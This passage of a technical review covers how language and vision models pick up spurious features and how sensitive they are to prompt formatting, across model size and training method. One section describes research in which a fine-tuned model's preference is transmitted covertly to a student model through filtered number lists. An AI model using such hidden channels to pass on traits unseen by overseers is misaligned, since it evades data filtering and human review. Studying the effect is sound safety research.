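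Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by building new training sets. They started with a classifier trained to withstand adversarial changes. For each training image, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until the classifier's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the original, then gave the adjusted image the original's label. Only the features that this robust classifier used should then predict the label. They built a control set the same way, using an ordinary classifier. They then trained new classifiers on each set with standard methods and tested them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes.

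| Training images | Training method | Accuracy, unaltered test images | Accuracy, changes up to 0.25 | Accuracy, changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Features of the robust classifier | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Features of the ordinary classifier | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The size of a change is the length of the vector of pixel differences, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The new classifier, trained on the filtered data with no special training method, had part of the original's robustness, which suggests that much of the weakness comes from the data.

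Ilyas and colleagues built another kind of training set, one that looked mislabelled to people. They altered each image slightly so that an ordinary classifier mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. A picture that still obviously showed a cat might be labelled "deer". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary pictures. When they chose the false labels at random, the new classifier correctly identified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing, and 87.9% of test images from a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

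One objection is that the alterations might also have strengthened some visible features of the false class. Ilyas and colleagues addressed this with a version in which a fixed rule chose the false label, so that every cat was labeled a deer. A classifier that relied on visible features would then have called real cats deer. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet version, so the invisible patterns must carry real information about the class. They don't explain every adversarial example, though. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who built some without using such patterns.

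### Whether self-supervised training learns the same features

In these experiments people supplied the labels. Pretraining is self-supervised, which means that the data provide their own answers, such as the next word of a text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features stay useful under self-supervised training. They rebuilt the restricted image sets and trained models on them by supervised learning and by three self-supervised methods. Contrastive learning teaches a model to match altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling has it fill in hidden patches, and diffusion has it remove added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each model's internal output and calculated

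$$\text{relative usefulness} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on the restricted images}}{\text{accuracy after training on the original images}}$$

Each feature set's overall score was its lowest relative usefulness under any of the four training methods. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. With supervised learning alone, the corresponding figures from Ilyas and colleagues' experiments were 0.854 and 0.823, so the large difference appears only when the other methods are included. Similarly, adversarial examples fooled supervised models of several architectures but seldom worked on a model trained by another method, even one with the same architecture.

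Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method, not real features. They require a real feature to help under every method, which is a stricter standard than Ilyas and colleagues used, and the earlier finding about supervised learning still stands. Their conclusion also doesn't mean that self-supervised models are safe. Non-robust features extracted from those models transferred just as poorly, which suggests that each method has its own shortcuts. The supposedly robust images also gave little protection against a stronger attack, which reduced accuracy to 0.23% for the worst of the four methods.

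The result is some evidence that pretraining does not teach a language model the quirks of a labelled dataset it will meet only later. If correct answers in some exam tend to be longer, for example, predicting internet text does little to teach a model that. But cues such as misspellings and exam numbering are part of the text a language model has to predict. One misspelling is good evidence that more will follow, whereas a faint pattern in the pixels hardly helps a model fill in a missing patch of an image. Pretraining should therefore teach these text cues well, whatever their value for a later task. This is an inference from images to text, and neither paper tested language.

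### More pretraining text

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, on amounts of text ranging from 1 million to 1 billion words. They also used the public RoBERTa-base model, which they estimate was trained on 30 billion words.

They then fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes, using examples that fitted two different rules. In one task, every sentence in the positive class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a". A model could do equally well by learning either the grammatical rule or the superficial one. In the test sentences, "a" came first whenever the main verb ended in "-ing", so the two rules gave different answers. There were 20 tasks, which paired four linguistic features with five surface features, such as sentence length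 or title-style capitalisation.

The score was the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic rule. It is 1 for a model that always follows the linguistic rule, −1 for one that always follows the surface rule, and 0 for one with no preference. If the two classes had equal numbers of sentences, a model that followed the linguistic rule on 90% of each class would score 0.8.

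Separate control tasks, in which only one rule fitted, tested whether a model could learn each feature. Nearly all the models could, including most of those trained on very little text, though models trained on less than 100 million words had trouble with two syntactic features. When both rules fitted, every model trained on up to 1 billion words mostly chose the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base regularly chose the linguistic rule, and it still chose the surface rule much of the time.

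Warstadt and colleagues measured how strong these preferences were by replacing a small share of the training sentences with ones that fitted only the linguistic rule.

| Pretraining text | Share of clarifying examples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | Not fully reached at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
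| About 30 billion words | Already mixed at 0% |

More pretraining therefore made the models depend less on surface features, although they could still detect them. Xun found a similar gap in the Pythia models between detecting a feature and being influenced by it.

The models relied on some surface features more than others. Most ignored sentence length even without clarifying examples. RoBERTa-base usually ignored whether the word "the" was present, even though its presence matched the labels perfectly. Models were much harder to steer away from title-style capitalisation, which is the closest of the five features to a formatting cue in a prompt. When the choice was between capitalisation and a rule about irregular past-tense verbs, the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words followed the verb rule reliably only when 1% of the examples were clarifying. RoBERTa-base needed only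 0.1%, or 10 examples in 10,000.

The step from 1 billion to 30 billion words changed the kind of text as well as the amount, because RoBERTa-base also learned from news and web pages that the smaller models never saw. The trend among the smaller models doesn't depend on that step. But all of these models learned a rule by fine-tuning, and a cue that no longer influences a classifier could still affect the next word that a base model writes.

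### Which of two features wins

A model that can detect a reliable feature may still use an unreliable one. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that this depends on how easily each feature can be extracted after pretraining and on how many training examples show that the unreliable one fails.

They measured ease of extraction by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to send someone the feature's value for every example when the recipient already has the inputs. The sender transmits the labels in blocks and trains a classifier on the blocks already sent, so that each new block costs less as the classifier improves:

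$$\mathrm{MDL} = -\sum_{k} \log_2 p_{k-1}(\text{labels in block } k \mid \text{inputs in block } k)$$

Here $p_{k-1}$ is the probability given by the classifier trained on the earlier blocks. A thousand labels take about 15 bits to encode if the classifier gives every correct label a probability of 0.99, and 1,000 bits if it gives each one 0.5. An easily extracted feature takes few bits in total because the classifier learns it quickly.

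The ratio $\mathrm{MDL}(s)/\mathrm{MDL}(t)$ compares a spurious feature $s$, which correlates with the label but does not determine it, with a target feature $t$, which does. A higher ratio means that the target is relatively easier to extract. Lovering and colleagues first trained a small network on lists of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network learned the right rule once 0.1% of its training examples contained 2 but not 1. When the target was whether the first and last numbers were equal, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network failed to learn the rule even with many examples that had the spurious feature but not the target.

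They then fine-tuned pretrained language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. In the training data, grammatical sentences also tended to have some irrelevant property, such as being longer or starting with "often". Across 20 pairs of features, models tended to need fewer counterexamples when the ratio was higher. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT (another model that fills in hidden words), −0.74 for RoBERTa and −0.67 for T5. Among the pretrained transformers, it was weakest for GPT-2 (−0.50), whose pretraining was most like that of current chatbots. When the target feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, the models learned the right rule even if the two always occurred together in the training data.

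Stronger pretraining could therefore improve a model's detection of a cue while reducing the cue's influence. For example, it might halve the description length of a dialect marker, from 10,000 bits to 5,000, but cut that of the sentence's meaning from 100,000 to 20,000. The ratio of the marker's description length to the meaning's would rise from 0.1 to 0.25, so the model should use the meaning more readily, even though it now detects the dialect better. If pretraining helped mainly with the dialect, the ratio would fall. Shi and colleagues' theory, by contrast, concerns whether a weak feature affects the prediction at all. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not vary ease of extraction and measure the effect on behaviour, so they haven't shown that it is a cause.

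Reinforcement learning seems to produce the same bias. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied Lovering and colleagues' ideas to models trained with rewards instead of labelled examples, and found that these models also favour the more extractable feature.

### Why counterexamples matter

A related experiment used a spurious correlation in MNLI, a widely used dataset for natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In the MNLI training set, the second sentence usually follows when it shares most of its words with the first. But "The manager saw the tourists" doesn't follow from "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists". The HANS test set includes many such counterexamples, and PAWS has similar ones for paraphrases, made by swapping words within a question.

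Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned models that differed in size and in the amount of pretraining text.

| Model | Pretraining text | Accuracy on HANS | Accuracy on PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base design, untrained | None | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 71.4% | 40.1% |
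| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 77.1% | 39.5% |

On HANS, tripling the parameters of BERT-base raised accuracy by about 9 points. Pretraining on ten times as much text, as RoBERTa did, raised it by about 12, although RoBERTa's training also differed in other ways. Fine-tuning for longer helped almost as much. Tu and colleagues got 62.5% from BERT-base by fine-tuning for 20 passes through the data, compared with 53.8% in an earlier study, even though accuracy on ordinary test examples had levelled off after about three passes.

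The pretrained models learned not to rely on word overlap from a small minority of examples in MNLI, rather than from pretraining alone. Of MNLI's 393,000 examples, 727 have a second sentence whose words all occur in the first but which doesn't follow from it. When Tu and colleagues removed counterexamples, starting with those that had the most overlap, accuracy on HANS fell, and most pretrained models were close to chance once 6.4% were gone. Removing the same number of examples at random did not cause this drop. RoBERTa-large held up slightly better than the others.

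This also explains the poor results on PAWS. The paraphrase training set has only 247 comparable counterexamples, and the sentences are longer and more complex. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on the test material, all of them soon reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching about 90% on PAWS, even with nearly 12,000 examples. Stronger pretraining thus lets a model learn more from each counterexample, as Warstadt and colleagues also found, but the training data must still contain some counterexamples.

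Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) extended this type of experiment to larger models in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They planted irrelevant patterns in 10% or 90% of the post-training data for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In one dataset, correct answers contained an unnecessary date. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates good answers, with DPO and KTO, which learn from judgements of which answers are better or acceptable.

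No training method was consistently best across the 162 trained models. Supervised fine-tuning scored about 40–48% on some of the questions about documents, compared with 30–34% for the preference methods, but it did worse on arithmetic. Raising the contaminated share from 10% to 90% sometimes reduced accuracy, sometimes made little difference, and improved it in some arithmetic tests. Shuieh and colleagues thought that larger models might be more robust but called the evidence inconclusive. All the models had already been instruction-tuned, so even a clear trend with size would not have isolated the effect of pretraining. Most of the planted patterns were in the answers, so the experiments tested what a model learns to write more than how it reacts to a user's prompt.

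### Written words and backgrounds in images

Models that connect images with text are a clearer example of stronger training creating a new sensitivity. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. That year, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI attached a handwritten note saying "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They also found units in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Captions often repeat words that are visible in a picture, so learning to read helps a model match pictures with captions. A classifier that couldn't read might still have misclassified the apple because the paper covered it, but the word would have had no effect.

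In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested CLIP models on photographs of animals with usual and unusual backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow and on grass, and found that accuracy dropped on the unusual ones. Larger CLIP models lost less accuracy, but training on more data did not reliably help unless the data was also of better quality. Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP models did, although the researchers had used a CLIP model to find the backgrounds that caused errors, which probably made the comparison less favourable to CLIP. If language models behave similarly, treating model size, amount of text and text quality as a single measure of pretraining strength could hide opposite effects. The effect of model size may also depend on the cue, since a larger model may be better at reading the note on the apple but depend less on the snow behind the polar bear.

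### Signals that depend on shared weights

A model can also learn from patterns that mean nothing to people and that most other models cannot use. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They filtered the lists, which never mentioned owls, and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on them. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of answers, up from 12%. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

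The preference generally did not transfer to a student built on a different base model. If the numbers had contained a subtle message about owls, a stronger model from another family should have been able to detect it. Putting the lists in the prompt instead of training on them didn't transfer the preference either. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher. Subliminal learning is therefore poor evidence that stronger pretraining makes models more sensitive to hidden cues, because the effect depends on the match between two models' weights and occurs through training.

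### Whether later training raises or lowers sensitivity

The effect of instruction tuning on sensitivity is disputed, and the best evidence comes from researchers who did the tuning themselves.

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, fine-tuned five base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three instruction datasets. Conventional instruction tuning trains the model to predict only the reply, not the prompt. The researchers gave each part its own weight:

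$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\Bigl[\lambda_p \sum \log P(\text{prompt tokens}) + \lambda_r \sum \log P(\text{reply tokens})\Bigr]$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the parts with a weight above zero. The conventional method sets $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r = 1$. The experiments varied each weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, excluding the case where both are zero. This gave 35 settings for each pairing of model and dataset, or 525 tuned models in total.

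The researchers measured sensitivity with the POSIX index on 5,000 prompts that had been misspelt, reworded or reformatted. The conventional setting was the least sensitive in only one of the 15 pairings. This is weak evidence against it, because with 34 alternatives it would rarely have ranked first by chance. The comparison with the untuned models is more informative. Conventional tuning often left a model more sensitive than its base version, and it did so for Llama-3-8B with all three datasets. Lower weights on the reply consistently reduced sensitivity.

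Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that a heavy weight on replies encourages models to memorise patterns in them. They also found that conventional tuning lowered the probability that models gave to the prompts, which might make instructions harder for them to interpret. Tuning may also have raised POSIX by making the models more confident. The probabilities of the correct replies mostly stayed about the same after tuning, which is some evidence against this, but POSIX depends on the models' own replies rather than the correct ones.

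Fine-tuning can have the opposite effect when the model is trained and tested on the same task. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* had Qwen3 models judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each model was fine-tuned on 10,000 examples that all used the same instruction, then tested with other wordings of it. The paper measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of the ranking score across these wordings.

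Before fine-tuning, sensitivity fell sharply as the models grew from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning then reduced it by about 54–71% in the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models. In the largest model, the changes were too small to distinguish from zero, perhaps because there was less sensitivity to remove. Even at that size, two differently worded training instructions for the same task had reliably different effects. Gemma-2-9B showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically clear. Mistral-7B did not show a difference in that direction.

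These results are compatible with those of Chatterjee and colleagues. A model trained on thousands of examples of one task may hardly need the instruction, so the wording stops mattering. General instruction tuning teaches a model to act on whatever instruction it gets, so it may be less likely to ignore the wording. The studies also used different measures, and neither tested this explanation directly.

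In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) looked for a training method that makes models robust on new tasks. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen3 base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of tasks. Each dataset had several prompt templates. They scored the models' answers with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 1.

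Training on several templates usually helped more than training on one. The most reliable approach, also among the simplest, was to use many templates but only one in each batch (the group of examples that produces a single update to the model). This raised Llama3.2-1B's score on the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363, and Qwen3-0.6B's from 0.308 to 0.449. Putting every template for an example into the same batch worked less well. The templates then pushed 57–64% of the parameters in conflicting directions, so their updates partly cancelled out.

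Multi-template training did not always help larger models, and several of the methods made Llama3.1-8B significantly worse on its worst template. After ordinary instruction tuning, larger models were not reliably less sensitive. The larger Llama model had a much smaller gap between its best and worst templates than the smaller one, but the two Qwen3 models had similar gaps, 0.31 and 0.34. Every training method Sadrieh and Štefánik tried left a gap of 40–57% of performance.

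They also tested two methods designed for robustness. PPCL penalises a model for giving different output probabilities to equivalent prompts, and CoIN trains it to represent equivalent prompts similarly and different ones differently. Neither reliably beat the simple batching method, although CoIN had the best average score on Qwen3-8B. CoIN did separate the representations as intended at the answer tokens, where training had applied it, scoring 0.74–0.79 on a measure of that separation, compared with at most 0.063 for the other methods. At the end of the prompt, before the model had seen an answer, CoIN's advantage shrank to 0.03 or less on the Qwen3 models and disappeared on the Llama models. PPCL made the Llama models' outputs more consistent on familiar tasks, but not on new ones.

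## Benchmarks that change a prompt's form but not its meaning

Most of the evidence on model size comes from testing finished models, which takes less compute than training new ones. Researchers give the models the same questions in several layouts or wordings and compare the scores. If only the form has changed, any reliable difference in the scores is due to the form.

### FormatSpread

The 76-point figure comes from FormatSpread, a tool that Sclar and colleagues built in 2023 to generate equivalent prompt formats and search them for the best and the worst. In its grammar, a format consists of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same fields and the same words in the labels. They can differ in the labels' capitalisation, the separators, the spacing between fields, and whether a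 list of options is numbered with letters, digits or Roman numerals. The researchers took all of these variations from prompts written by people, and they excluded unnatural combinations, such as a line break after each label but none between the fields.

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, used the same components and gave an example of two equivalent formats, shown below with the pens question filled in.

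| Part of the prompt | First format | Second format |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Question: A shop sells pens in packs of 12. How many packs do I need for 100 pens? | QUESTION- A shop sells pens in packs of 12. How many packs do I need for 100 pens? |
| First option | A) 8 | 1. 8 |
| Second option | B) 9 | 2. 9 |
| Space for the answer | Answer: | ANSWER- |
| Between the parts | A space | A line break |

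Testing every format on a whole dataset would take too much computation, so FormatSpread uses a random sample of formats and a fixed budget of questions. It treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over possible accuracies. At every step, it draws an accuracy from each distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a new batch of questions, and updates that format's distribution with the results. Suppose one format has answered 18 of 20 questions correctly and another has answered 12 of 20. If all accuracies were considered equally likely at the start, the two distributions now have means of about 86% and 59%. The weaker format will rarely produce the higher draw, so most of the remaining questions will go to formats that could still be the best. FormatSpread uses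 half its budget to look for the best format and the other half to look for the worst.

Sclar and colleagues applied it to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten formats for each and keeping the solved examples and their order the same. The median spread was 7.5 points, so the 76-point spread was far from typical, but on a fifth of the tasks every Llama-2 setting had a spread of at least 15. The sensitivity remained in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, in an instruction-tuned version of Falcon-7B, and in prompts with more solved examples. The format could also change which model did better. When either the 13- or the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in a different format.

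These results are dated, since the models are from 2023 or earlier. The 76-point figure comes from a single model, Llama-2-13B, on its most sensitive task. Sensitivity remained in the largest Llama-2 model, but it may have been weaker there than in the smaller ones.

### A single character between examples

More recent models' scores can still vary widely with a prompt's form. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates one solved example from the next. They tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B, all instruction-tuned. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?".

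GPT-4o's 45.6-point spread does not represent how it performed with most separators. Its mean across all 30 was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, which implies that the question mark alone accounts for more than half the variance. A question mark is also an odd separator, because it normally ends a question.

When Su and colleagues named the separator in the prompt, models became more robust, and Qwen2.5-7B gained 14.2 points on MMLU. The models had probably had trouble telling where one example ended and the next began. This explanation is simpler than the Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which a separator can act as evidence about the source of a text. In a separate lookup task, the better separators also drew more of the model's attention to the parts of the examples that it needed.

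### Evidence that sensitivity falls with size

On tests like FormatSpread's, frontier models' results vary far less than those of small models. Seleznyov and colleagues compared four models on ten tasks, with two solved examples in each prompt.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points |
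| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points |

High accuracy can't explain GPT-4.1's small spread, since it was barely more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. On individual tasks, the two frontier models still had spreads of up to 8 to 10 points. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because small models varied much less when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options instead of checking the generated text. The four models also differ in data and post-training as well as size.

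The same objection applies to comparisons between generations of one company's products. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024) tested OpenAI models on the same tasks with prompts in plain text, Markdown, JSON, and YAML. GPT-4 was generally more consistent across formats than GPT-3.5, and GPT-4-turbo was the least affected by format. But one version of GPT-4, GPT-4-32k, solved 76.2% of HumanEval's programming problems with its best format and 22.0% with its worst.

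In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested eight chat models, including different sizes from the same family, on four datasets with 12 prompts for each question. They measured how often a model got a question right with one prompt and wrong with another. They state in the abstract that larger models are more robust, but in their results sensitivity did not consistently fall with size. Llama3-70B was the most stable, followed by two small models, InternLM2-7B and Llama3-8B. The Qwen1.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters were about equally sensitive. The ranking also depended on the task. Qwen1.5-14B was stable on commonsense questions but was the most sensitive of all eight models on competition mathematics.

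Size made more difference when the prompt included solved examples. Without examples, four Qwen1.5 models with up to 110 billion parameters had similar sensitivity on the commonsense questions. As the number of examples rose, the larger models became less sensitive than the smaller ones. This fits the idea that stronger models make better use of evidence about the task, though all four had also been post-trained.

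High accuracy limits how large this measure can be, as it does for the spread. If a model averages 95% across the prompts, its correctness can differ between at most 10% of prompt pairs. Zhuo and colleagues count anything under 10% as high robustness, so any model averaging above 95% automatically counts as highly robust. On the three easier datasets, more accurate models were also less sensitive, and this limit alone would produce some of that pattern.

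### Sensitivity inside the model

Qin and colleagues made the broadest comparison, covering 50 open models from six families. They measured changes in the models' internal computation as well as in their answers. Their unit of analysis is the "interaction", the effect a group of words has together beyond the effects of its parts. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone.

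To calculate interactions, the researchers hide different combinations of words and record the model's output each time. Let $v(x_{T})$ be the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer when only the words in $T$ are visible. The interaction of a group of words $S$ is then

$$I_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_{T})$$

The interaction between two words is the output with both visible, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the output with neither. Suppose the log-odds of the meaning "beginner" are 2.0 with both "green" and "hand" visible, 0.3 with "green" alone, 0.2 with "hand" alone and 0.1 with neither. The interaction is 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.6, so most of the effect comes from the combination.

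In one case, a model had to say which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt template switched its choice from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so a combination that had supported the right answer now counted slightly against it.

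The overall sensitivity score compares each important interaction under one template, $I_S$, with the same interaction under another, $\hat I_S$:

$$\frac{|I_S - \hat I_S|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|I_S| + |\hat I_S|\bigr)}$$

The score averages this ratio over interactions, questions and pairs of templates. An interaction that stays the same contributes 0, one that doubles contributes 0.67, and one that reverses sign contributes 2, the maximum. The "lay eggs" pair therefore contributes about 0.03 and the group with "NOT" contributes 2.

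Within each series, larger models were less sensitive, and almost every instruction-tuned or chat model was less sensitive than its base version. Adding one solved example to the prompt also reduced sensitivity considerably. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only some of their parameters, were more sensitive than ordinary ones. These findings held on two multiple-choice benchmarks, where the five templates differed only in details such as letter case and separators, and on open-ended tasks with paraphrased or reordered instructions.

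But even the best scores were high, ranging from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. An interaction that kept its sign but became about 4.5 times as strong would contribute 1.27. Most of the important interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. When the answer changed, about half reversed sign, and only 2.7 to 6.8% kept both their sign and approximate size.

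The improvement with size was also uneven. Larger models were more stable mainly in interactions among up to a third of the words in the question and its options. Interactions among more than two thirds of the words were the least stable to begin with, and neither size nor fine-tuning made them much more stable.

It is uncertain how far this reflects the model's actual reasoning. There is one interaction for every combination of hidden words, so the interactions add up to the model's output by construction, and the exact fit is no evidence that the model works in these units. Qin and colleagues do show that the strongest 3 to 5% of interactions come close to reproducing the output by themselves. But the method depends on sentences full of masked words, which larger models might handle better. In the method's favour, models with lower scores also gave the same answer more often across templates.

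### Evidence against a steady fall

In some model families, the larger model was more sensitive. The Llama-2 figures in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* come from *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), which tested 11 wordings of each user request. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases, people checked and corrected them, and a GPT-4 model then judged how likely each reply was to beat a reference reply. For questions about images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) combined four ways of labelling the options with four delimiters and three separators to make 48 formats. It also rotated the options to remove the effect of their order. Su and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3.1.

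| Models compared | Form that varied | Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat, 7B and 70B | Wording of the request | Standard deviation of win rate | 13.3 points | 15.6 points |
| Gemma-1.1, 2B and 7B | Wording of the request | Standard deviation of win rate | 11.8 points | 19.1 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Character between examples | Spread in accuracy | 29.1 points | 40 points |
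| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B and 32B | Layout of the options | Spread in accuracy | 7.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Gemma-3, 4B and 27B | Layout of the options | Spread in accuracy | 3.9 points | 5.9 points |
| GPT-5.2, nano and mini | Layout of the options | Spread in accuracy | 4.2 points | 4.2 points |

The rise in Llama-2 is not steady, because the 13-billion-parameter model had the highest standard deviation of the three, 16.3 points. The rise also may not reflect a real loss of stability, since the smallest model's average win rate was only 19.5%, which left little room for its scores to fall, while the largest averaged 29.2%. For scores between 0 and 1 with mean $m$, the standard deviation can't exceed $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. The standard deviations of the three Llama-2 models were roughly 34%, 38% and 34% of that limit, so the smallest and largest models were about equally stable. The two Gemma-1.1 models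 were at roughly 33% and 41%, so the larger one still looks less stable after the adjustment.

Low accuracy may similarly have hidden some of the sensitivity in the smaller Gemma-3 model, which averaged 34% on the image questions, compared with 45% for the larger one. The improvement in Qwen2.5-VL is more convincing, because its two sizes had similar averages of 77% and 81%. That improvement may be larger than stated, since Rosenthal and colleagues report a spread of 7.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the lowest and highest accuracies they list for it are 9.1 points apart. The smaller Qwen model still beat the larger one in 7 of the 48 formats.

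*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested 61 prompts on eight open models and two closed ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using questions about images and video. The closed models appeared more sensitive, since their accuracy varied by more than a threshold in every category of prompt, while many of the open models stayed under it. But many of these prompts changed the task. One told the model to act as a careless student who often makes mistakes, and the closed models' accuracy fell by about half. Another said that option A had a 25% chance of being right. A model that follows instructions closely should respond to such prompts, so the result doesn't show greater sensitivity to unintended cues.

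The prompts with misspellings, poor grammar, stray punctuation or all capitals are a better test, and on these the pattern reversed. These features reduced the accuracy of the open models but not of the closed ones. Ismithdeen and colleagues thought the closed models' robustness was "likely due to stronger pretraining and instruction tuning", but they couldn't separate the effects of the two in their experiment.

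Their results also include three sizes of one open model family, InternVL2.5. On MMStar, a benchmark of questions about single images, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 50.0% with the simplest prompt. Its average across all the prompts, excluding the highest and lowest tenth of scores, was 43.6%, a loss of 6.4 points. The 8- and 38-billion-parameter models lost 0.9 and 1.3 points. Most of the improvement came between the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models, as it did on the other two benchmarks.

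Newer frontier models still have this problem. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open models did when the researchers altered individual words or added context, although padding the prompt had relatively little effect on it. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on seven question-answering tasks. The average accuracy range across formats was more than 30 times as large for some models as for others. Mehta separately measured how often a program could extract an answer from the reply, because a change of format can make extraction fail without affecting the model's knowledge.

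*LANTERN* (2026) provides less evidence about the effect of size than its conclusion suggests. It cites the low accuracy of Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, as a sign that scale alone doesn't ensure robustness, but a model can have low accuracy without losing much of it when the prompt is altered. As in Qin and colleagues' comparison, tuned models withstood altered prompts better than base models did. However, the test also measured how well models follow instructions, which puts any base model at a disadvantage.

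Together, the comparisons are reasonable evidence that sensitivity falls from very small models to medium-sized ones, and from small open models to frontier models. They don't support a steady fall within every model family. All the models in the table of size comparisons had been through post-training, so the fall could be due as much to post-training as to pretraining.

### Influence without a known cause

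A change in accuracy shows that the prompt's form affected the model's answers, but not whether the model treated the layout as just a feature of the prompt or as evidence about the writer.

Some of the influence of a prompt's form has a mechanical cause that doesn't require the model to guess anything about the writer. Rosenthal and colleagues found that certain delimiters make a model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, merge an option's label with the punctuation beside it. For instance, "(A)" may become "(A" and ")", so the token "A" that the model should give as its answer never appears in the prompt. Models with such tokenizers often lost accuracy in these formats. Gemma-3's tokenizer kept the labels separate in every format, and Gemma-3 varied least of the seven models in the main experiment.

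If a paraphrase suggested a certain kind of writer, and models from one family had learned similar associations from similar text, those models should do well and badly on the same paraphrases. Cao and colleagues measured agreement between models' rankings of the paraphrases with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Models from the same family agreed only slightly more than models from different families. W was 0.443 for the three Llama-2 models and 0.401 for three models of about 7 billion parameters from different families, while three random rankings would average 0.333. All three Llama-2 models had the same worst paraphrase in only 2% of cases, compared with just under 1% expected by chance.

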